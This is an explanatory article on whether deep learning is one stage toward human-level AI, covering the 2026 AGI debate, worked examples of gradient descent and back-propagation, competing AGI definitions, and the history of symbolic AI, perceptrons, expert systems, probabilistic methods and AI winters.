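# Deep Learning as a Stage on the Way to Human-Level AI

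## What does it mean to call deep learning one stage in a longer effort?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training networks made of many layers of simple units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to reduce error. Nearly every well-known AI system of the 2020s uses deep learning, including large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The effort to build intelligent machines is much older. It was named "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, and other methods led the field before deep learning did. Some researchers think deep learning will reach human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people's intellectual abilities. Others think it is one of several advances needed to get there, or a detour.

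The disagreement was sharp in autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, amid talk that AGI (artificial general intelligence, the current name for roughly the same goal) had arrived or soon would. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him AGI came years ago, with the first language models. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, had been using Astra and said it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark.

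On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. In a post quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car yet drives itself under all conditions despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also carries a reader's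 fair objection that the teenager arrives with 17 years of training.

### How a network learns

A network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a single unit multiplies its input by one weight, w. The input is 2, the correct answer is 10, and w starts at 3, so the unit outputs 6. A loss function measures the error, here as the squared difference, which is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss as w changes, 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so increasing w slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. After many such steps, w settles near 5, and the unit has "learned" to output 10. A deep network does the same with millions or billions of weights at once. *Ten Years after ImageNet*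 (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form, in which each layer multiplies the output of the layer below by a grid of weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss over N examples, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ, w) is the network's answer to example i and yᵢ is the correct answer. An algorithm called back-propagation finds the slope for every weight by working backwards from the output layer.

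AlexNet brought deep learning to wide attention in 2012, when it won an image-labelling contest by a large margin. It had eight layers and sixty million weights, and training took six days on two graphics processors.

People had to label AlexNet's training pictures by hand, but a language model needs no such labels because the correct answers are words already in the text. Chawla and colleagues give the example of hiding the word "language" in "Julia is a better language than Python". The network predicts the hidden word, and the error in its prediction goes back through the layers as before. Predicting the next word of a text works the same way. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which each word's internal representation changes according to the words around it, so that "Python" in that sentence represents a programming language and not a snake. After this training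 on text, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

### Two aims in one conjecture

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a funding request. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men. They proposed to work from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it".

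The sentence contains two aims, to describe intelligence and to build a machine that performs. In 1955 these could seem like one task, since anyone who wanted to program a machine to form concepts would apparently first have to work out how concepts form. Deep learning separates the two aims. Engineers can describe the learning procedure exactly, as in the example above, and the procedure then finds weights that let a network recognise cats or finish sentences, even though nobody has described how to do either. Chawla and colleagues remarked in 2022 that researchers still did not fully understand why networks like AlexNet can handle images they were not trained on. Mathematics now has a similar gap. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof,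 although the checkers have passed it.

Some researchers want both to build capable machines and to understand intelligence. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said his original goal was to "build AI and understand the mind" in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, wrote in *The Book of Why* that deep learning had produced "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. Pearl concedes most of what matters to someone who wants machines that perform, but his complaint is serious for someone who wants to understand intelligence, and better test scores would not answer it. Someone could therefore see deep learning as a late stage in building intelligent machines and still an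 early stage in understanding intelligence.

### The three views

The stage view is that deep learning is progress toward human-level AI, but that getting there requires further advances in method. The sufficiency view is that deep learning is enough if developers refine it along present lines and scale it up, using the same basic method with larger models, more data and more computing power. The dead-end view is that success in deep learning, or in language models, is not progress toward human-level AI.

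Hassabis sees deep learning as one stage in a longer effort. In April 2026, he named several problems that researchers still had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Models do not update their underlying knowledge when they encounter new things, they lose track of information during long tasks, and they make elementary reasoning mistakes even though they can solve difficult mathematics problems.

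Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, comes close to the sufficiency view. He wrote after the Riemann proof that models had needed domain knowledge, context and know-how to be useful in other fields, but that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", and that models will soon automate AI research itself (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes the post at length). His prediction about AI research makes him harder to classify. If a language model discovered a new method that led to human-level AI, present methods would have been enough to find the missing piece but not to reach the goal without it, and Hassabis could also claim to have been right. Agüera y Arcas goes further than Wang, since by his definition the method has already sufficed. He argues, in Musser's account, that predicting text well demands so much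 knowledge of the world that a system which masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest built on unfamiliar puzzles, is usually cited for the dead-end view. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls an older podcast interview in which Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years", because language models had drawn money and attention away from other approaches. He was criticising language models, not all deep networks, and that distinction also matters for LeCun. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* summarises LeCun's position that language models will not be enough and that researchers should build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave, predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly.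 LeCun's world models are also deep networks, so he is close to the dead-end view about language models but holds the stage view about deep learning, and evidence against language models alone would not count against his own programme.

The border between the stage and sufficiency views is also less firm than the definitions suggest, because nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as an advance in method rather than a refinement. Chawla and colleagues think the transformer's contribution to information retrieval may be one of the biggest innovations of its decade, yet the transformer is still a layered network that learns by back-propagation. If a change of that size let models keep learning, supporters of the stage view would call it the missing advance, while supporters of the sufficiency view would call it a refinement. The two sides could avoid some of this disagreement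 by naming beforehand which changes would count as advances.

### Three claims inside the stage view

People who say that deep learning is "only a stage" usually mean several things at once:

- Continuity: deep learning builds on earlier work in AI.
- Lack: deep learning lacks something that human-level AI requires.
- Distance: human-level AI is therefore not close.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Continuity has good support. AlexNet's type of network dates back at least to the 1990s, and Chawla and colleagues credit its late success to a very large set of labelled pictures and to graphics processors that made training practical. But someone who believes in sufficiency can accept this history, since the final stage of an effort also builds on earlier ones. The claim of lack doesn't depend on continuity either. A critic might hold that deep learning falls short precisely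 because it threw away what earlier researchers had learned about reasoning.

Human-level AI could be decades away even if deep learning needs no new ideas, because the necessary computers, data and electricity could take that long to supply. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal already distinguished between a lack of computing power and a lack of ideas. It allowed that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory, but judged that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

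Hassabis thinks that current models lack something AGI needs but that AGI is close, a position the phrase "only a stage" makes hard to see. In the same year that he listed what models could not do, he shortened his estimate for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. These views are consistent, because a missing piece makes AGI distant only if it will take a long time to find, and Hassabis rejects that premise. He may be wrong, and his forecast is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. He has spent his career on the project, and Tom's Guide notes his admission that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

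### One research programme or several?

Calling deep learning a stage assumes that it and the other stages belong to one effort. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to examine that assumption. He argued that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of commitments that they refuse to give up and a belt of auxiliary ideas that they change when results go wrong. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes lead to new discoveries, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

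The Dartmouth conjecture is the obvious candidate for a core in AI, and nearly everyone in the field accepts some version of it. But unlike Newton's laws, which astronomers could use to decide where to look, the conjecture gives researchers no idea what to build. The Dartmouth proposal lists two quite different places to start. One is a speculation that much of human thought consists of "manipulating words according to rules of reasoning". This grew into symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by written rules. The other, under the heading "Neuron Nets", is the question of how a set of artificial neurons could form concepts. This is the starting point of connectionism, the attempt to produce intelligence with networks of simple connected units. Deep learning is its present form. Each approach has its own core, and the two cores compete. Committed symbolists think that intelligence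 consists in the rules, while committed connectionists expect the rules to emerge from training, if they exist at all.

So AI looks more like several rival research programmes that loosely share a goal than like one programme in Lakatos's sense. That weakens the idea of a single sequence of stages, but it also clarifies what it could mean to say that deep learning lacks something. The missing piece might be an auxiliary idea, such as a better memory, that connectionists could add without giving up their core assumptions. Or it might come from the core of a rival programme, such as explicit rules or Pearl's models of cause and effect, in which case the connectionist programme would have to absorb a rival or be replaced by one.

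### What would count as human-level AI

People who hold these three views all talk about human-level AI, but they often mean different things by it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish machine-learning papers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a definition that requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

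| Definition | Work that counts | Whom the system must beat | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (AGI) | Most economically valuable work | Humans, level unstated | Counts by its share of the total |
| AI Impacts (HLMI) | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Counts in full |
| Forecasting Research Institute (AGI) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional | Left out |

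Suppose a system works on its own and outperforms people at programming, accounting, legal drafting and most other office work, but is a mediocre counsellor and has no body. It might pass OpenAI's test if office work makes up most of the economy's value, though the Charter gives no way of measuring that. Its counselling alone would make it fail the Institute's test. If it improved until it beat nine professionals in ten in every desk occupation, it would pass the Institute's test but still not count as HLMI, because it could not mend a roof. A robot that could mend the roof would also not count as HLMI if it cost more than a roofer. Conversely, a cheap machine that beat the ordinary worker at every task but trailed the best tenth of lawyers would arguably count as HLMI and fail the Institute's test.

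Musk and LeCun's exchange reads differently with these definitions in mind. Self-driving cars and household robots are directly relevant to HLMI but hardly relevant to the Institute's definition. The Riemann proof is extraordinary work in one occupation. It is relevant to every definition but satisfies none. Musser makes a related distinction between level and breadth of ability, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

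Loose definitions affect the boldest claims most. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, specified no definition or test when he said of AGI that "I do think we're there", and adds that no generally accepted test exists. Even forecasts with written criteria have this weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting website, too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of the field, and too lax because it omits long projects and original scientific insight. A model could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

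## What were the earlier stages, and what did each leave behind?

The history of AI before 2012 falls roughly into five stages: heuristic search and logic, the perceptron, expert systems, probabilistic methods, and the revival of neural networks. The stages overlapped. Frank Rosenblatt was building perceptrons while other researchers wrote the first search programs, and the 1986 paper that revived neural networks appeared when enthusiasm for expert systems was at its height.

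### Search and logic

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. They wanted to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems, according to *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The program treated a proof as a path through a branching tree, in which each branch is a step that the rules of logic allow. It mostly worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for an established statement of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. The programmers also gave it rules of thumb, called heuristics, for dropping unpromising branches. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, according to *A Brief History of AI* by Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022). History of Information's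 *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* notes that it found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85.

The program needed heuristics because search trees grow so fast. If a game offers 30 options at every move, there are 900 possible sequences of two moves and 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, of ten. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take almost 19 years to check all the ten-move sequences. Faster hardware helps little with this combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in a week, but would need 17 years to look just two moves further ahead. A heuristic that keeps only the three best-looking options at each move cuts the ten-move search to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 sequences, but the program will then miss any good plan that starts with a bad-looking move.

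Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, kept its strategy separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. The strategy, means-ends analysis, was to compare the present state with the goal and choose an action that would reduce the difference. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Take the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc is on the wrong peg, so the program tries to move it. Smaller discs are in the way, so it first tries to clear those, and so on until it reaches a disc that can move.

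The program could solve puzzles like this one, but the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM) that techniques that worked startlingly well on textbook logic disappointed elsewhere. Puzzles have exact goals and few legal moves, while most practical problems have neither, and a heuristic that narrows the search well in logic may be useless in medicine. The mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI research in the early 1970s and blamed much of the disappointment on researchers' failure to account for the combinatorial explosion. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote the passage in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

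Search still works well where the moves and the goal are clearly defined. In 1968, three researchers programming a robot called Shakey published A*, which became a standard method of finding routes. A* scores each partial route by f = g + h, where g is the distance covered and h is the estimated distance left, and always extends the route with the lowest score. If h never overestimates, A* finds a shortest route. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, also searched a tree of moves. It used deep networks to select candidate moves and evaluate positions, where Newell and Simon had used handwritten heuristics.

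### The perceptron

Rosenblatt, a psychologist, thought the symbolic researchers had begun with the wrong question when they asked what logical structure a system must have to show some property X. He instead asked "what kind of a system can evolve property X?", and thought one could often build such a system without knowing that structure beforehand. His Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through a layer of 512 adjustable weights, as Haigh describes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM).

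A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training lowers the weights on the inputs that were on if the unit fires when it should not, and raises them if it fails to fire when it should. Toosi and colleagues describe a version on an IBM 704 computer that took 50 attempts to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

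In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved how little a single layer of weights can compute. The simplest case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, their weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. A single unit that computed exclusive-or would have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it stays silent, so 0 ≤ t.
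- With only x₁ on, it fires, so w₁ > t.
- With only x₂ on, it fires, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs on, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training will find weights that work.

A hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, solves this problem. Unit A fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, meaning at least one input is active, and unit B fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, meaning both are. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and it fires when the total exceeds 0.5.

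| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These weights are easy to choose by hand, but researchers had no practical way to make a network learn them. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct answer, and the training data contain no correct answers for A and B.

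Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned networks with one layer. They had only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" for deeper networks, and although they said researchers should test it, few did. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, argue that the field accepted the judgment so readily because of a philosophical prejudice in favour of breaking thought down into logical parts. Hubert Dreyfus was a long-standing critic of symbolic AI, which is a reason for some caution about his account of why it won. A plainer reason, which the brothers also mention, is that symbolic programs were proving theorems on the computers of the day, while perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

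Deep networks still use Rosenblatt's basic unit, though without the hard threshold.

### Expert systems

By the 1970s, many symbolic researchers had concluded that their programs lacked knowledge more than reasoning power. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) showed how much a program could do if its world was small enough for one person to describe completely. Users typed English sentences, and the program answered them and moved simulated blocks around a table. Winograd wrote a subroutine for each verb, so interpreting a command such as "pick up" meant running the steps for picking something up. SHRDLU could work out what a pronoun referred to and say whether any object was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it. But Winograd had to describe everything in advance. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that Winograd later admitted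 he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue, and that SHRDLU was never reliable even with blocks.

Each expert system was limited to one specialist task. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, using about 600 rules drawn from interviews with doctors. One rule was roughly "if the bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then it is probably bacteroides, with confidence 0.6". A separate program, the inference engine, worked backwards from possible diagnoses to the facts that would support them, and asked the doctor for any missing facts. If the answer was wrong, the builders could trace the rules that led to it, ask an expert which one was at fault, and rewrite that rule. Toosi and colleagues write that MYCIN diagnosed as well as human experts and significantly better than medical interns.

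XCON was the best-known commercial system. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose customers ordered VAX computers in many different configurations. XCON turned each order into a workable specification for the factory, a job that had required lengthy review and testing. Its first release had only 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but Toosi and colleagues give the same sum as added revenue over nearly four years. Both accounts suggest that XCON was useful, though its exact value is uncertain.

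The rules in expert systems were expensive to maintain. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work, according to Communications of the ACM. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but they had to hire specialists who were also scarce to run it. Few could afford to, and the market collapsed.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which also began in the 1980s, aimed to overcome the narrowness of expert systems by writing down common sense. Lenat planned to connect a logic engine to an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, which he estimated would take 2,000 person-years to encode. Cyc was then supposed to know enough to learn the rest from books and newspapers. It never reached that point. One reason, according to Haigh, is that nobody could make such a large body of knowledge consistent. For example, "Dracula is a vampire" is true of the novel, but it contradicts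 the equally sensible statement that there are no vampires. An encoder can mark each fact with the context in which it holds, but then someone must encode how to recognise the context. A private company still licenses Cyc, which has grown to some 30 million rules.

Handwritten rules are still everywhere in ordinary software. In the 1990s, programmers began to call them "business logic", and rules also became central to network security. Hardly anyone now thinks of either use as AI.

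### Probability

Confidence scores like MYCIN's were a weak point because the rules that produced them were largely arbitrary. Judea Pearl developed a more principled alternative, the Bayesian network, and set it out in a 1988 book. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it.

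Suppose that 1% of patients have a blood infection, that 10% have flu regardless of whether they have an infection, and that a patient has a fever exactly when they have at least one of these illnesses. Then 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9%, of patients have a fever. Finding a fever raises the probability of infection from 1% to 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. If a test then shows that the patient has flu, the probability of infection falls back to 1%, because flu fully explains the fever. A rule that "fever suggests infection" doesn't produce this drop unless someone adds an exception for flu, and another for every other cause of fever.

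The arrows also reduce how many probabilities the network needs. A full probability table for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries (2²⁰). If no variable depends directly on more than three others, the network needs at most 160 (20 × 2³). Still, someone usually has to decide where the arrows go, and exact calculation can become impractical in large networks with many connections. Bayesian networks remain useful for diagnosis and for reasoning about cause and effect, including in the social sciences.

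Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used probability in a different way, on speech. Many researchers thought a machine could not process language without knowing about the world. Their favourite examples were sentences like "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", which look alike but have different grammar. To parse them, it seems, a machine must know that there are fruit flies but no time flies. Jelinek's group used a hidden Markov model instead of trying to write such facts down. The model treats the words as a hidden sequence that the program must infer from the sounds it receives. It combines two probabilities: how well a word fits the sound, and how often that word follows the one before it.

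If someone says "recognise speech" indistinctly, the sound of the last word might fit "beach" with probability 0.6 and "speech" with probability 0.4. But in the training text, "speech" follows "recognise" once in 100 times and "beach" only once in 10,000. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for "speech" and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for "beach". It therefore chooses "speech", without using the meaning of either word.

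To count word sequences, IBM needed a huge amount of electronic text, which was hard to find in the 1970s. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By 1984, the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech using the same basic method.

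A typical hidden Markov model predicts the next word from the last word or two, so it cannot connect a pronoun to a name ten words earlier. In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh links these models to today's chatbots, pointing out that large language models also use very large bodies of text to choose a plausible next word. The two kinds of model share that task and a reliance on data, but a hidden Markov model of this kind works from how often short sequences occurred, while a transformer computes its probabilities from thousands of words of context, using representations it learned in training.

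### The revival of neural networks

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how back-propagation could train hidden layers. Rosenblatt had already described a probabilistic version of sending errors backwards through a network, in chapters that Minsky and Papert left out of their mathematical analysis, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus.

A network with one hidden unit shows how back-propagation works. Suppose an input of 2 passes through a weight w₁ = 1 to the hidden unit, then through a weight w₂ = 3 to the output. The hidden unit has the value 2 and the output is 6. If the correct answer is 10, the squared error is 16. Back-propagation starts at the output, where the slope of the error is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. The weight w₂ multiplies a hidden value of 2, so its slope is −8 × 2 = −16. The hidden unit reaches the output through a weight of 3, so the slope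 at the hidden unit is −8 × 3 = −24. The weight w₁ multiplies an input of 2, so its slope is −24 × 2 = −48. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises to 1.48 and w₂ to 3.16. The output becomes 9.35, and the squared error drops to about 0.4.

Backpropagation could train hidden units without target values for them, which Rosenblatt's rule needed but lacked. Backpropagation does need slopes, and a hard threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so researchers replaced thresholds with smoother functions.

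The first prominent success was in reading handwritten digits. Researchers at Bell Labs, including Yann LeCun, began with ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built their technology into commercial cheque-reading machines. LeCun used convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights to every part of a picture. A network that has learned to detect a curved stroke in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere, and it has far fewer weights to learn. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a network with this kind of structure in 1980.

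Neural networks still stayed on the margins for years, largely because they needed more data and computing power than most researchers had. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) counts 26 years between the back-propagation paper and hardware powerful enough to fulfil its promise. The change came first in speech recognition. Working at Microsoft in 2009, Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a transcription system the company had spent more than a decade developing, according to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes.

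The 2012 ImageNet competition convinced many more people. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, missed the right label on 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Some competing programs used specialised algorithms that their designers had refined for years.

AlexNet's two main ideas, convolution and back-propagation, were more than 25 years old. Its success owed much to labelled pictures and graphics processors, but it also used newer techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The result therefore does not show that data and computing power were all that the older ideas had lacked.

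### One effort or one name?

Haigh doubts that these stages make up a single effort. On the page for his *AI History Project*, he writes that there is "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s, and he treats AI as a brand. He says in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, that he does not mean this as an insult. In his view, every discipline works partly as a brand, but AI is unusually vague about which methods it includes, and whether a piece of work counts as AI depends more on people, institutions and funding than on its technical content. For instance, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a route-finding method that is older than A* and closely related to it, but nobody called it AI because he had no connection with the field. The US defence research agency ARPA classed its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did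 not think of Jelinek's work that way. Bender (2026) similarly complains that people apply the term to "diverse and unrelated technologies" without a precise definition.

Haigh's best evidence is the treatment of neural networks. By the 1980s, the leading AI textbooks had dropped them. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 textbook. Patrick Winston left them out of his, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the two areas that people now associate most closely with neural networks. Work continued in engineering schools and psychology departments, under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. As late as 2011, few machine learning specialists were interested when the chair of the main European AI conference invited them to join its programme committee. Deep learning practitioners took up the name AI in large numbers only after deep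 learning had succeeded.

All this shows that the name is a poor guide to the methods. The methods may still have built on one another, since techniques can accumulate under other names, as back-propagation did. Following the name may even make the history look more broken than it was, because it tends to leave out the successes. Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM that AI shrank whenever conventional methods advanced, because people defined it as whatever computers could not yet do. Once a phone could beat a grandmaster or plan a route, chess and route-finding no longer seemed to need intelligence.

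A better test of each stage is whether later researchers used what it produced. The first stage left behind tree search, which AlphaGo used in a form Newell and Simon would have recognized. Their larger hope, that one set of heuristics would work for every kind of problem, failed. Later theorem provers and chess programs far outperformed the originals, using methods that bear little resemblance to human thought. So the first stage's techniques support the cumulative reading, but the failure of its theory of the mind counts against that reading.

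The perceptron best fits the view that progress in AI has been cumulative. Researchers kept its units and adjustable weights, and identified and fixed its flaw. But this continuity was within connectionism, and most people who called themselves AI researchers at the time had no part in it.

Expert systems fit Haigh's picture better. Deep networks contain nothing derived from the rules in XCON or Cyc. Language models have arguably given machines the broad everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted, but his method contributed almost nothing to that result. People who worked on Cyc for decades could reasonably feel that a rival approach had overtaken them.

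The history of probabilistic methods supports both readings. Jelinek's generation predicted words from large amounts of text, and today's language models still do. In Pearl's networks, each variable stands for something a person can name and conclusions come with reasons, whereas a deep network's weights have no such labels. Pearl has dismissed current systems as "just fitting a curve to data", so he at least does not regard deep learning as the next step in his own work.

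Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards, does not fit neatly into any of the five stages and is strong evidence of continuity between them. Toosi and colleagues trace it from Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1956, which learned to play better than Samuel did, through a backgammon program of 1992 to AlphaGo. Other lines of research faded. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life, which included insect-like robots and programs that evolved, as one of the three main approaches, with symbolic AI and connectionism. A list of stages drawn up that year might well have ended with artificial life. The usual five partly reflect hindsight, since historians now choose the stages that help to explain deep learning.

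The revival of neural networks supports Haigh's view of the name and his opponents' view of the technique. It also complicates the argument that deep learning will be replaced because it replaced earlier methods. A method that seems to have reached its limits could lose to rivals built on different principles, as expert systems did, or return with its principles intact, as the perceptron did.

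## Did AI research go through repeated booms and collapses?

Most histories of AI include two collapses. In the standard version, researchers of the 1950s and 1960s promised too much, funders lost patience, and a first "AI winter" (a sharp fall in funding and interest after high expectations) lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Expert systems revived funding, but when they disappointed, a second winter began in about 1987. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives this account and draws lessons from it for the boom in language models.

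The evidence is good for the second AI winter but much weaker for the first. Thomas Haigh, the historian who doubts that AI is a single effort, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the first never happened.

### Three blows to funding

In the decade before 1966, US government agencies spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM had raised hopes by producing readable sentences such as "The price of crude oil is determined by the market", but it had used simple, selected text. Ten years later, one program's translation of a Russian article on space biology began "Biological experiments, conducted on various/different cosmic aircraft". The program had given two translations of one word, and the reader had to choose between them.

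Both examples appear in the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC (1966), a panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". In a test with physics documents, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output by hand improved it but cancelled the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged about $33. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

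ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, whether or not the work helped practical translation, but funders acted mainly on the report's discouraging findings. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. The decline may have begun earlier, since Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* soon after the report that only a small number of US institutions had machine translation projects.

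The next setback came in Britain, where the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for a general view of AI. He prepared it in two months. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divided the subject into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as speech recognition or working out the structure of chemicals. Category C was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, and consisted mostly of building robots that mimic human abilities by stacking blocks or playing games.

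Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain modelling, and considerably less in the work meant to bridge them. The lack of a bridge was more damaging than a complaint about slow progress, because he thought AI was hardly a field at all without one. In his view, automation had more in common with control engineering, and brain modelling with neurobiology, than the two had with each other.

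Accounts differ on why the council wanted the report. According to an overview added to a later copy, the council wanted an unbiased view of the field. McCarthy, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, wrote that the report was meant to help the council decide on funding requests. Haigh says in Communications of the ACM that it was specifically intended to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. The report led to what the overview calls a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade.

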